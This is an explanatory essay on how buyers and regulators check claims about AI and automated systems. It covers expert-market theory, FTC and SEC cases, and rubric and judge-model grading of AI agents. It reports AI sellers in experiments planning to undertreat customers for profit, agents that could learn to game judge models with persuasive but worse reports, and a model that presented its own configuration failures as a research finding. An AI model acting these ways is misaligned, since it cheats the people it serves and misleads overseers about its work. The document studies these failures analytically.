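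### When rules make sellers honest

Markets for repairs and medical care have survived for centuries with the same problem. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the standard theory of when these markets work well, which later experiments turned into a game. A customer is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the seller knows which. A minor treatment costs the seller $2 and fixes only small problems, while a major one costs $6 and fixes both. A solved problem is worth $10 to the customer, who can instead stay away and receive $1.60.

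The seller can cheat by giving a minor treatment for a big problem (undertreatment), giving a major one for a small problem (overtreatment), or charging for a major treatment after giving a minor one (overcharging). If sellers compete and care only about money, the theory predicts the following:

| Rule | What the seller does | Price | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gives the minor treatment, charges for the major one | $3 | $2 |
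| Verifiability: the customer can see which treatment was given | Treats honestly | $3 minor, $7 major | $5 |
| Liability: the seller must solve the problem | Solves it, charges for the major treatment | $5 | $5 |

With no rule, the customer expects the minor treatment, which works half the time and is worth $5 on average. Sellers pricing in whole dollars can therefore charge at most $3, because at $4 the customer would do better to stay away. Verifiability works through profit margins. At prices of $3 for the minor treatment and $7 for the major one, the seller earns $1 from either and has no reason to choose the wrong one. At $3 and $9, the seller would profit from overtreating. Liability rules out undertreatment directly. Sellers still overcharge, but customers expect this and competition lowers the price.

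Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory with people playing for real money. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, give these results from the markets with competing sellers and no liability:

| Rules | Customers who bought | Undertreatment of big problems | Customer's average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | $1.21 |
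| Reputation: customers can recognize sellers from earlier rounds | 85% | 64% | $0.94 |
| Verifiability | 88% | 53% | $2.18 |
| Both | 93% | 36% | $2.59 |

With no rules, nearly three-quarters of customers bought, even though they would have earned more by taking the $1.60 instead. They knew how much they had earned in each round. Reputation alone attracted more buyers but left them worse off, while verifiability clearly helped.

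These remedies are difficult to apply to automated decision systems. Liability requires someone who can show that the problem wasn't solved. A driver notices that the car still won't start, but an advertiser can't point to a particular sale that would have happened anyway. A seller could still accept liability for an average, for example by refunding its fee if a holdout test finds no extra sales. Verifiability lets buyers check what the seller did, but an advertiser can often confirm that an ad appeared without learning whether it changed anybody's mind. Reputation depends on the opinions of earlier customers, who could not judge the product either. Lenders can detect failure more easily than advertisers, because a scorecard that approves too many bad borrowers produces visible losses.

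### AI models as sellers

Recent experiments have used AI models as the expert seller. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, in some markets with human customers and in others that were entirely simulated. Erlei and Meub simulated whole markets with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The table shows the share of customers who bought in one-round games. The AI sellers in the table were told to maximize their own earnings.

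| Sellers | Customers | Bought with no rules | Bought under liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 66% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | People | 44–50% | 77–78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 | 0% | 100% |

The human markets kept going because customers were more trusting and sellers more honest than in the simulations. Only 15% to 20% of the human sellers' decisions involved overcharging, although they had an incentive to overcharge and no reputation to lose. The simulations alone would suggest that hidden quality destroys trade, as Akerlof argued.

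The simulated markets also changed when GPT-5.1 played for 16 rounds. Sellers cut their prices, and from the fourth round almost every customer bought, although sellers still planned to undertreat nearly every big problem. Erlei and Meub found that the AI customers paid attention to the price and ignored what the seller stood to gain from each treatment. The four customers in a market earned a total of $55 over the game when they could recognize individual sellers and $160 when they could not. They would have received $102 for never buying. The effect reversed when sellers had no stated objective, with customers earning $184 if they could recognize sellers and $103 if they could not. Verifiability had helped human customers, but it did not consistently help the AI customers.

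The seller's instructions mattered more than these rules. GPT-5.1 sellers told to care only about fairness, or only about the total earnings of both sides, almost never undertreated anyone. The sellers told to maximize total earnings usually charged so little that they lost money, which no business could sustain.

In another of Erlei's experiments, human sellers could hand their decisions to Claude and choose its objective, and human customers played for real money. With no other rules, 80% of customers bought when they could see the chosen objective, compared with 66% when they could not. Disclosure also cut the share choosing a self-interested AI seller from 53% to 11%. This is the most encouraging result for buyers of AI services, but the experimenter guaranteed that the displayed objective was the real one. A company could display one objective and give its AI another, so its customers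 would have to trust the disclosure too.

Only the experiments with human customers show how people respond to AI sellers, and those experiments lasted one round with small stakes. The simulations show how two models behave under particular instructions, and newer models may behave differently. Neither includes a firm that buys a system, uses it for years and has to justify the expense to its board.

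### A crash that did not come

In *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020), Tim Hwang, who had worked on AI policy at Google, warned that online advertising could collapse as the subprime mortgage market did in 2008. Automated auctions trade people's attention much as banks traded bundles of home loans, and buyers in both markets know little about what they are getting. Hwang argued that bots and unseen ads had inflated the value of online advertising, and that a loss of confidence could suddenly bring down prices and the many free services that advertising pays for.

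Online advertising revenue in the United States kept growing, from about $140 billion in 2020 to about $259 billion in 2024, according to the trade association IAB. A crash could still come, but the market has proved much less fragile than the comparison with subprime debt suggested.

The growth does not prove that the ads were worth their price. Bad mortgages became obvious when borrowers stopped paying, and banks that had borrowed heavily against them then had to find money quickly. An ad that causes no sales leads to no such default, because the advertiser has already recorded it as an expense and nobody has lent money against it. The sales reports may also look excellent. Hwang may have been right that many buyers overpay, but wrong that they would all discover it at once. The response to the eBay result is consistent with this, since only about a ninth of the firms to which it applied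 most directly acted on widely publicized evidence against one kind of ad.

### What survival says about quality

The survival of a product is evidence of quality only to the extent that a bad product would have disappeared. Suppose half of the hiring systems on the market are good, and 90% of the good ones are still on sale five years later. If employers can recognize bad systems, so that only 10% of those survive, then 90% of the surviving systems are good. If employers can't recognize them and 80% survive, the figure is

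0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) ≈ 53%

which is hardly better than the original half.

A lender's long use of a scorecard is fairly good evidence that it judges approved applicants well, but weak evidence that it is right about the people it rejects. Long use of brand ads is little evidence of how many visitors they bring in, since firms with useless ads kept buying them as often as firms with useful ones.

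Cancellation can be just as poor a guide to whether a system works. Wisconsin withdrew its dropout warnings although the best estimate of their effect was positive, and some of the firms that copied eBay may have lost visitors to a rival. An employer that asks a seller for references will hear from customers who have renewed. It would learn more by asking those customers how they would know if the system stopped working.

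## How sellers' claims are checked

Suppose a company advertises a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Checking that claim can lead to three findings. The claim is false if the detector classifies only 53% of texts correctly. It lacks support if the seller never ran a proper test, even if the detector is in fact 98% accurate. The claim may also be true and well supported even though the detector does not help a particular buyer, for instance because the buyer's staff never act on the results.

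Tushnet (2021), in *challenging defendant's clinical proof claim is falsity, not lack of substantiation*, reports how a federal court in California distinguished false claims from unsubstantiated ones. A claim is false if evidence contradicts it, and unsubstantiated if the evidence is missing or inconclusive. The distinction matters most when nobody can observe the outcome. An employer can hardly prove that a hiring score picked the wrong people, but a regulator can still ask the seller what evidence it had.

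| Check | Claim is false | Claim lacks support | System does not help this buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's trial on past data | Yes, for the buyer's own cases | No | Partly |
| Accreditation of ad metrics | Yes, for counts of ads and viewers | Yes | No |
| Bank's validation of a model | Yes, for loans it granted | Yes | Partly |
| Federal or state regulator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Private suit in California | Yes | No | Only in proving a loss |
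| Payment by result | No | No | Yes, if the contract pays for the right result |

### A trial on the buyer's own cases

In the simplest check, the buyer runs the system on old cases whose answers the buyer knows and the seller does not. Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model this way. A very small trial can be enough when the claim is far from the truth. For example, a marketing agency could test the detector by generating 20 product descriptions with an AI model and counting how many the detector recognizes as AI-written. A detector that recognizes 98% of such texts would miss three or more of the 20 less than 1% of the time, while one that recognizes 53% would almost always miss that many.

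The agency should also run texts its own staff wrote, because a detector that flags everything would catch all 20. It should hold back some texts for a second round in case the seller adjusts the detector after the first.

A buyer who is not convinced by a seller's claims can decline to buy without anyone's permission. But testing a system on past data requires known outcomes. Lenders don't know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, and advertisers don't know whether their ads caused sales unless they run an experiment. Even a hospital with good records can use them to check only whether the alerts would have been right, not whether its doctors would have acted on them.

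### Accredited counts

Advertisers often cannot run such a trial because the seller holds the records. The Media Rating Council, an American industry body, accredits companies that count ads and audiences. Independent accountants audit each company to check whether its methods follow the council's standards. Under one standard, a display ad counts as viewable if at least half of its pixels are on screen for one continuous second.

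The council's best-known case concerns Nielsen, whose television ratings advertisers and networks use to set prices. During the pandemic, Nielsen stopped sending technicians into the homes where it measures viewing. Networks complained that its figures had become too low, and the council reviewed them and found that Nielsen had understated viewing by adults under 50 by roughly 2% to 6% in February 2021. The council suspended Nielsen's accreditation that September and restored it for the national ratings in April 2023. Nielsen paid no fine, and the industry kept using its ratings during the suspension.

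Such an audit can show that a count is wrong or that its method is unsound, but it does not cover what the ads achieved. The retargeting shop could have an accredited count of the 10,000 people who saw its ad and still lose money on the campaign.

### Validation inside banks

Banks buy many of their models, and American supervisors expect them to check what they buy. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance known as SR 11-7. According to the consultancy Protiviti (2026), the guidance divides validation into three elements: conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring, and outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what happened.

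A bank can run an outcomes analysis of a vendor's scorecard without seeing the vendor's code. If defaults differ too much from the predictions, it can recalibrate the scorecard, adjust its output or restrict its use.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the 2011 text on April 17, 2026, keeps the three elements and still calls for outcomes analysis of vendors' models. It also calls for "effective challenge", or criticism by experts independent enough to be objective and influential enough to bring about changes. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but they can act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

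The new text is also narrower: it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of those systems. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models. The new guidance doesn't cover applicants the bank refused, so a bank could follow all of it and never learn that its scorecard leads it to reject people who would have repaid.

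### The demand for evidence

American advertisers need evidence before they make a claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, adopted this rule in a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer. As *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* explains, a claim made without a reasonable basis breaks the law whether or not it is true. Evidence that turns up later may persuade the FTC to drop a case, but the claim still broke the law.

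The FTC (1984) set out how much evidence it expects advertisers to have. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have such tests. Otherwise the amount depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts consider reasonable. The cost factor could favour sellers whose results are hard to measure. For example, the agency could not reasonably demand a billion-person experiment from a firm that promises a 5% return on advertising, but it could still object that the firm had no basis for choosing 5%.

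The detector at the start of this section was sold by Workado, which claimed that it could tell human from AI-generated text with more than 98% accuracy. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, although customers mostly submitted marketing copy. In testing, it correctly classified about 53% of nonacademic AI-generated text. The FTC charged that the claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, so it did not have to say which of the three applied.

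The 53% figure covers only AI-generated text, so Benesch, a law firm, goes too far in comparing it to a coin flip. A detector that flagged 53% of such text and almost no human writing would be useful, though it would fall far short of what the ads claimed.

Workado paid no penalty. The FTC says its final order requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, keep that evidence, and notify customers of the settlement. The proposed order had a 20-year term, with some exceptions.

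### Scanners in schools

Evolv sold weapons scanners to more than 800 American schools. According to the FTC, it advertised that they would detect all weapons, ignore harmless objects and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. A school learns about a missed weapon only if somebody finds or uses it. This is a form of the selective labels problem that lenders face. In October 2022, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. The school raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of all students without weapons were flagged, a school of 1,000 would have to search about 500 students every morning.

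Evolv's marketing also cited a test by what it called a fully independent third party. According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the test, worked with the testers to remove unfavourable findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the testers' conferences. A school that read the report could not have known any of this. It could have learned more by sending staff through the scanner with test objects.

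The November 2024 settlement let certain schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but it didn't refund the fees they had already paid. Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, explained that under a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, the part of the law the agency was using allows only injunctions, not repayment of money. Another commissioner, Holyoak (2024), thought even the right to cancel went too far. The settlement also bars Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy or the results of any test.

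### What "zero bias" means

IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, claimed that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates in the world. The FTC compared this claim with public tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, in which the software did not rank among the best hundred. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC, it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and variants of those pictures. Any customer could have looked up the ranking, but checking the number of faces required access to the company's records.

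IntelliVision also claimed that its software had "zero gender or racial bias". People disagree about what makes a system unbiased, so this claim is hard to prove false. Ferguson declined to choose a definition in his statement on the case. He argued that IntelliVision could have specified one but had not, so it needed support for every meaning that a reasonable customer might give the words. One such meaning is equal error rates across groups, and the software's error rates differed substantially.

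Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* dates the FTC's final order against IntelliVision to January 8, 2025. The order bars the company from making claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing.

### Easier cases

The FTC has kept bringing such cases, but recent ones often involve claims that are easy to disprove. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen cases since 2024 over false or unsupported claims about AI. Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses.

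In May 2026, Cox Media Group and two smaller firms agreed to pay $930,000 over a service called Active Listening. They had told small businesses that it used AI to target ads based on conversations near people's phones and other devices. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data and consisted of email lists bought from data brokers and resold at a large markup. Some customers may well have been satisfied with their sales, but the FTC didn't have to measure whether the ads had worked, because the advertised product did not exist.

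According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about them. Sellers therefore face more legal risk for a fake product than for a mediocre one.

### Investment advisers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers in March 2024 over their claims about AI. Delphia had said its AI used clients' personal data to help predict which companies would do well. It had not built such a system, and it continued to make the claim after admitting this to SEC examiners in 2021. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser and had advertised AI-driven forecasts that it did not provide. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

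The SEC examined what the firms had built rather than how well they invested. A client whose portfolio rose by 8% could not tell from that gain whether AI had been involved or what another adviser would have earned. Investment advisers must also be able to substantiate factual claims in their advertisements when the SEC asks, so the agency can act when an adviser lacks evidence for a claim, as well as when the claim is false.

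Both cases are closed. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the SEC has since made false AI claims an enforcement priority, and that investors filed several class actions over such claims in 2026. These investors can show a measurable loss, the fall in the share price, but buyers of the AI product usually cannot.

### One error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a system that summarizes patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* gives its advertised rates as less than 0.001% for "critical hallucinations" and less than 1 per 100,000, which is the same rate, for "severe" ones. The Texas attorney general investigated and called the rates "likely inaccurate", which Pieces denied.

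It would take an enormous test to support such a claim. If the true error rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n summaries is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a tester to be 95% confident that r is below 1 in 100,000, this chance has to fall to 5% at that rate, so

n ≈ 3 / r = 300,000 summaries without a single severe error

Confirming the advertised rate of one severe error per 100,000 summaries would require a doctor to read about 300,000 of them. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work. Refuting the claim would take much less reading. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a hospital that read 3,000 summaries would have a 95% chance of finding at least one severe error, compared with 3% if the advertised rate were true.

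The error rate also depends on what Pieces counted. One error per 100,000 sentences would be one per 2,000 summaries if each summary had 50 sentences. The September 2024 settlement requires Pieces to disclose how it defines and calculates any accuracy metric it advertises (Troutman Pepper, 2024). Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that the company may instead have an outside auditor substantiate its figures. Pieces must also tell customers about known harmful uses and any payments to people who endorse its products.

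Pieces paid nothing under the settlement, and its terms run for five years. A breach counts as initial evidence that the company violated the state's consumer law, under *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58* (Texas Public Law). The state can reopen the matter at any time, and hospitals can still sue. Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in 2025. The settlement gives hospitals better information about the error rate but did not establish the rate itself.

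### Advertisers against Meta

Private buyers have a harder task than regulators. In a Ninth Circuit appeal about a supplement, Judge Erickson held that California's consumer laws do not let private plaintiffs enforce the requirement that sellers have evidence for their claims. Plaintiffs must show that a claim is false, so a seller whose results nobody can verify is fairly safe from lawsuits by its customers. The case that Tushnet describes is an exception because the seller had cited studies as clinical proof. If the studies do not provide that proof, the seller's claim to have it is false whether or not the product works.

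DZ Reserve v. Meta concerns "potential reach", the estimate Meta shows advertisers, before they buy an ad, of how many people might see it. Outsiders could partly check this figure. MediaPost's *Advertisers Battle '11th-Hour' Meta Arbitration Bid* traces the suit to an industry report that Facebook's estimate for each American state exceeded that state's population. According to *Facebook User Reach Litigation*, a page by the advertisers' lawyers, Cohen Milstein, the estimate for people aged 18 to 34 in Chicago was about four times the number who had accounts. The lawyers also obtained internal documents in which, they say, Meta executives acknowledged that the figure included duplicate and fake accounts.

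Even so, an inflated audience estimate does not by itself show that an advertiser lost money, because the advertiser may have received everything it paid for. The plaintiffs argue that the estimates led them to buy more ads and pay higher prices, so they must show what they would have done with accurate figures. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, argued that what advertisers would have done varies too much to be decided in a single trial, but the appeals court disagreed in 2024.

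The class covers advertisers who used Meta's buying tools between August 2014 and October 2021. One lead plaintiff had spent about $1 million and the other about $379, and the smaller sum shows why most advertisers would never sue on their own. A jury was due to hear the case in October 2025, but in August Meta asked to send most of the claims to private arbitration. The judge refused because Meta had waited seven years, and Meta appealed. The case was still open in late 2026, eight years after it began, without a verdict or any payment to advertisers.

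### Warranties

A buyer who gets the seller to promise a result in the contract doesn't have to prove deception. Under such a warranty, the seller owes a refund or repair if the product falls short, even if the promise was honest. Offering a warranty can also be evidence of quality, because warranties cost sellers of bad products more.

A refund guarantee costs the seller of a useless product more than the seller of an effective one, and how much more depends on how well anyone can measure the result. Suppose an advertising firm charges $100,000 and promises a full refund unless a randomized experiment finds a statistically significant increase in sales. The table compares the representative retail campaign, whose true return is 25%, with a useless one.

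| People in the experiment | Expected refund, profitable campaign | Expected refund, useless campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | $73,000 | $95,000 |
| 2 million | $5,000 | $95,000 |

With the smaller experiment, the warranty costs an honest seller nearly as much as a dishonest one, so the honest seller has little reason to offer it. With the larger experiment, only a seller with effective ads could afford to offer it. Warranties therefore work best for outcomes that are already fairly easy to verify, such as the default rate of approved borrowers.

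### Paying for each resolved query

Under payment by result, the buyer pays only when the system achieves a result that both sides have agreed on. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, has sold its AI support agent Fin for $0.99 per resolution. Under its published definition, a query is resolved if the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory, or leaves the conversation after the agent's last answer without asking for more help.

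Under the second part of the definition, a request counts as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help. The support firm from the section on proxies gets 10,000 requests a month. If 8,000 customers leave this way but only 6,400 have had their problem solved, the firm pays $7,920, or about $1.24 for each problem solved. If 1,400 of those 6,400 would otherwise have found the answer on the help page, the price is about $1.58 for each of the 5,000 problems that the agent was needed to solve. The firm can't tell from the bill whether the contract is still a bargain.

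Under a stricter definition that counted only explicit confirmations, the seller would have to charge $7.92 per confirmation to earn the same amount if 1,000 customers confirmed. It would also earn more by making the agent pester people for confirmation. The buyer and seller could instead phone 200 random customers, and the buyer could pay for the estimated share of solved problems. As calculated earlier, this estimate runs from about 58% to 70%, a difference of nearly $1,200 a month at $0.99 per problem.

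Buyers can exploit the definition too. A firm that pays only for resolutions can send the agent its hardest queries and answer the easy ones itself. A contract therefore has to specify which queries the agent receives, how long a customer must stay silent before a query counts as resolved, what happens if the customer returns through another channel, and who counts the resolutions.

Advertising has the same difficulty. If a shop paid for every sale that followed a retargeted ad, it would pay mostly for sales it would have made anyway.

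### Cost, access, independence and speed

The checks that give a buyer an answer quickly tend to have the least access to the seller's records.

| Check | Who pays | Access to data | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's trial | Buyer, often little | Buyer's cases and the system's answers | High, if the seller doesn't know the answers | Days or weeks |
| Accreditation | Mainly the company under audit | The company's methods and records | Outside auditors, working to the industry's standards | Months or years |
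| Bank validation | Bank | All loans granted, but often not the vendor's code | Depends on who reviews the model | Before use, then as loans mature |
| FTC, SEC or state | Taxpayers | Can demand internal documents | High | Often years |
| Private suit | Lawyers, who hope to win fees | Internal documents, after a long fight | A court decides | DZ Reserve: over eight years |
| Payment by result | Buyer, through the price | Usually the seller's own count | Low, unless the buyer audits | Every bill |

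The Evolv case shows that even a successful regulator can be slow. More than two years passed between the stabbing and the settlement, and schools signed many more contracts in that time. A trial with test objects would have taken a morning, but it would not have revealed that the company had influenced its independent test. A buyer of an expensive system therefore has reason both to run its own trial and to ask for the right to audit the seller's evidence.

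### Claims that no check reaches

The FTC's rule applies only to objective claims. A seller needs evidence to promise 20% fewer resignations, but not to promise "smarter hiring", which no test could contradict. Strict enforcement may therefore encourage sellers to make vaguer promises.

Some precise and truthful claims also mislead. A third of the accusations made by the school's essay detector were false, but no regulator would object to its advertised rates if they came from a sound test.

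Other claims are specific but too expensive to test, such as a 5% return on advertising. Some are impossible to test, such as a consultant's claim that an AI agent's strategy memo earned a company $10 million last year. The consultant may have a model that produces this figure, but a contract that paid a share of the gain would only lead the parties to argue about the model.

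## Grading an AI agent's work without an outcome

People can grade an AI agent's strategy memo even when nobody can tell whether it earned the company $10 million. Developers use such grades in place of the unseen outcome, both to compare agents on reports, plans and research proposals and as rewards in training.

### Work that a program can check

An agent that writes software is easier to grade. A test runs the agent's code on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one, so anybody can repeat the test and get the same result. The code may still fail on inputs that nobody tested. Formal mathematics mostly avoids this problem, because a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step and accepts only valid proofs. A mathematician then has to check only that the formal statement matches the intended one.

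Some research can also be checked automatically. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery, and scored every attempt on public benchmarks. An agent that tries many methods against one benchmark may find only methods that work on that benchmark, so the researchers also tested the best ones on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over. The agents' best methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

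Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly for safety, because they could use a benchmark to determine whether a fix worked. When a fallible person judges whether research is sound, an agent's mistakes can go unnoticed.

A program can check that the columns in a strategy memo's tables add up, but not whether the firm should enter the Canadian market. Readers could at least check how an agent reached its conclusions if they had the records. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with code, but only 38% with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Without those records, readers can't tell whether the agent got a result on its first attempt or picked it from 50.

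### Four ways to grade a plan

Suppose a firm asks agents A and B for a plan to enter the Canadian market. It can grade the plans in four ways.

| Method | What the grader does | What the grade measures in place of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Expert grading | Reads one plan and gives it a score, say from 1 to 5 | The expert's opinion of the plan |
| Pairwise comparison | Reads both plans, in random order and without names, and picks the better one | Which plan experts prefer |
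| Rubric | Marks each item on a written list of criteria as met or unmet | How much of the list the plan satisfies |
| Judge model | An AI model does any of the above | A prediction of what an expert would say |

Scores from 1 to 5 are hard to compare, because one expert's 3 may be another's 4. Pairwise comparison avoids this. After many comparisons, the evaluator can turn the wins into scores with the formula

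ln(p / (1 − p)) = score of A − score of B

where p is the share of comparisons that A wins. If A wins 75%, its score is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than B's. But A may win only because B is worse, and a firm that followed either plan might lose money.

A rubric breaks one large judgement into small ones, such as "states the current tariff" or "compares at least three cities". The score is the share of criteria met, often with more weight on the important ones. This makes graders more consistent, but the score doesn't reflect any good idea or fatal flaw that the criteria don't cover.

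A judge model receives the task, the agent's plan and usually a rubric, and returns verdicts with reasons. It can grade thousands of plans overnight. Before anyone relies on it, experts should grade a sample of the same plans to measure how often the judge is wrong.

### A judge for bankers' spreadsheets

In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on unusually realistic work. Their dataset, BankerVerifierBench, has 24 tasks of the kind junior investment bankers do, such as valuing a company or modelling a merger, which take a banker five hours on average. An AI agent produced a set of files for each task. Each task's rubric had between 67 and 128 criteria, for a total of 2,464 across the dataset. Two practising bankers independently marked every criterion as met or unmet, and a senior reviewer settled the disagreements. The agents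 met 66.3% of the criteria.

The bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria. If their mistakes were independent, each would have been wrong on about 4%.

The researchers then compared four judging systems with the bankers' final verdicts. Their own system, Gandalf, works as an agent itself. It opens the spreadsheets and slides, decides which checks to run and can use the same tools as the agent that did the work, but it cannot alter the files. Running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, it was wrong on 9.2% of the criteria and cost about 41 cents per task. Gandalf was most reliable on simple facts and struggled with anything that required looking at a page or following a number through several files:

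| What the judge checks | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| A figure matches the source | 4.8% |
| The required sections and files exist | 4.9% |
| A calculated figure is right | 7.0% |
| Signs and totals follow accounting conventions | 10.9% |
| A value agrees across sheets or files | 15.4% |
| Fonts, colours and layout are right | 16.1% |

A rival system, AutoRubric, did only slightly worse, with 11.1% wrong, although it read only the record of the agent's steps and not the finished files. Direct access mattered more in a second dataset, about personal errands, where a criterion might be whether the agent had actually sent a message. There Gandalf was wrong on 5.3% of the criteria, and a system that graded from a text snapshot was wrong on 21.8%. Dücker and colleagues, who designed Gandalf, have not released the second dataset, so nobody else can repeat that comparison.

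Judges with tools did less well in *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested judges on 516 recorded attempts at web searches, database work and office tasks. Tools raised the judges' F1 score by 0.13 on average, but only to 0.72. F1 balances missed errors against false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect judge. The judges with tools ran on only two models, both older and cheaper than the best now available.

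The banking results are strong evidence that a cheap judge can tell whether a spreadsheet meets a detailed list of requirements. They don't show that it can tell whether the valuation was right or the merger was a good idea. The rubrics contain few such questions, which may be one reason the bankers agreed so often.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

Gandalf's error rate and its F1 of 0.864 imply that it passed about 93% of the criteria the bankers considered met and 13% of those they considered unmet. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled in this batch, so its overall pass rate was almost exactly right, but they would not cancel for every agent. An uncorrected judge makes good and bad agents look more alike than they are. Gandalf would report a pass rate of about 85% for an agent that met 90% of the criteria, and about 37% for one that met 30%.

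The correction is the one a school can use to estimate how many essays an AI model wrote. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good work and 30% of bad work, and that it passes 60% of an agent's reports. If g is the share of good reports, then

0.90 × g + 0.30 × (1 − g) = 0.60

g = (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50

An estimated half of the reports are good. This estimate is only as precise as the judge's two error rates. If those rates come from 100 good and 100 bad reports that experts have checked, and the judge has graded 1,000 new reports, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%.

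Now suppose the agent learns to persuade. Its reports are no better, but they have a confident summary and anticipate the judge's usual objections, so the judge now passes 50% of the bad ones. The pass rate rises to

0.90 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.70

An evaluator who still uses the old error rates will calculate that 67% of the reports are good, although the true share is still 50%. A passing grade is also weaker evidence that any single report is good, because 64% of the reports that pass are now good, down from 75%.

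This is another example of Goodhart's law, and it is likely because training rewards whatever raises the grade. If confident reports pass more often, training will produce more of them, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive.

Experts could detect the change by grading 200 recent reports. About 100 would be bad, and the judge would have passed roughly 50 of those instead of 30, a much larger difference than chance would produce. This works only if the experts can recognize a bad report that was written to pass. If the confident summary persuades them too, their grades will also show an improvement that didn't happen.

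A judge's accuracy on ordinary work is therefore weak evidence of how well it will hold up in training. Dücker and colleagues did not test whether a more accurate judge produces better agents, and the work in their dataset came from agents that had never trained against Gandalf. The judge's instructions can also change the grades. When the researchers gave Gandalf written guidance on banking conventions, the share of criteria it marked as unmet rose by 2.2 percentage points, with no measurable gain in F1. Two companies that use the same judge with different guidance could report different pass rates for identical work.

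### Epoch's staff grade the models

An organisation can avoid judge models by having its own staff grade the work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, does this with tasks from its own work and holds the models to the standard it expects of employees. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own Google account, about the same information as a new employee, and one attempt with no human help.

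In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. The paper warns that this does not mean a model can do 65% of the job, because it may have met the easier items. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at designing experiments or interpreting results. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, which a reader who saw only the finished report might have believed.

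In November, Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Epoch's standard is demanding, and some of its tasks may have no equivalent elsewhere. Epoch also dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, so the scores understate how much of the organisation's work a model could take over.

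An average score also doesn't show how rarely a model meets every criterion. The benchmark AA-Briefcase gives models projects that would take several weeks, with thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of criteria but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. A report that meets 65% of the criteria may need an hour of corrections or may have to be thrown away, depending on which criteria the model missed.

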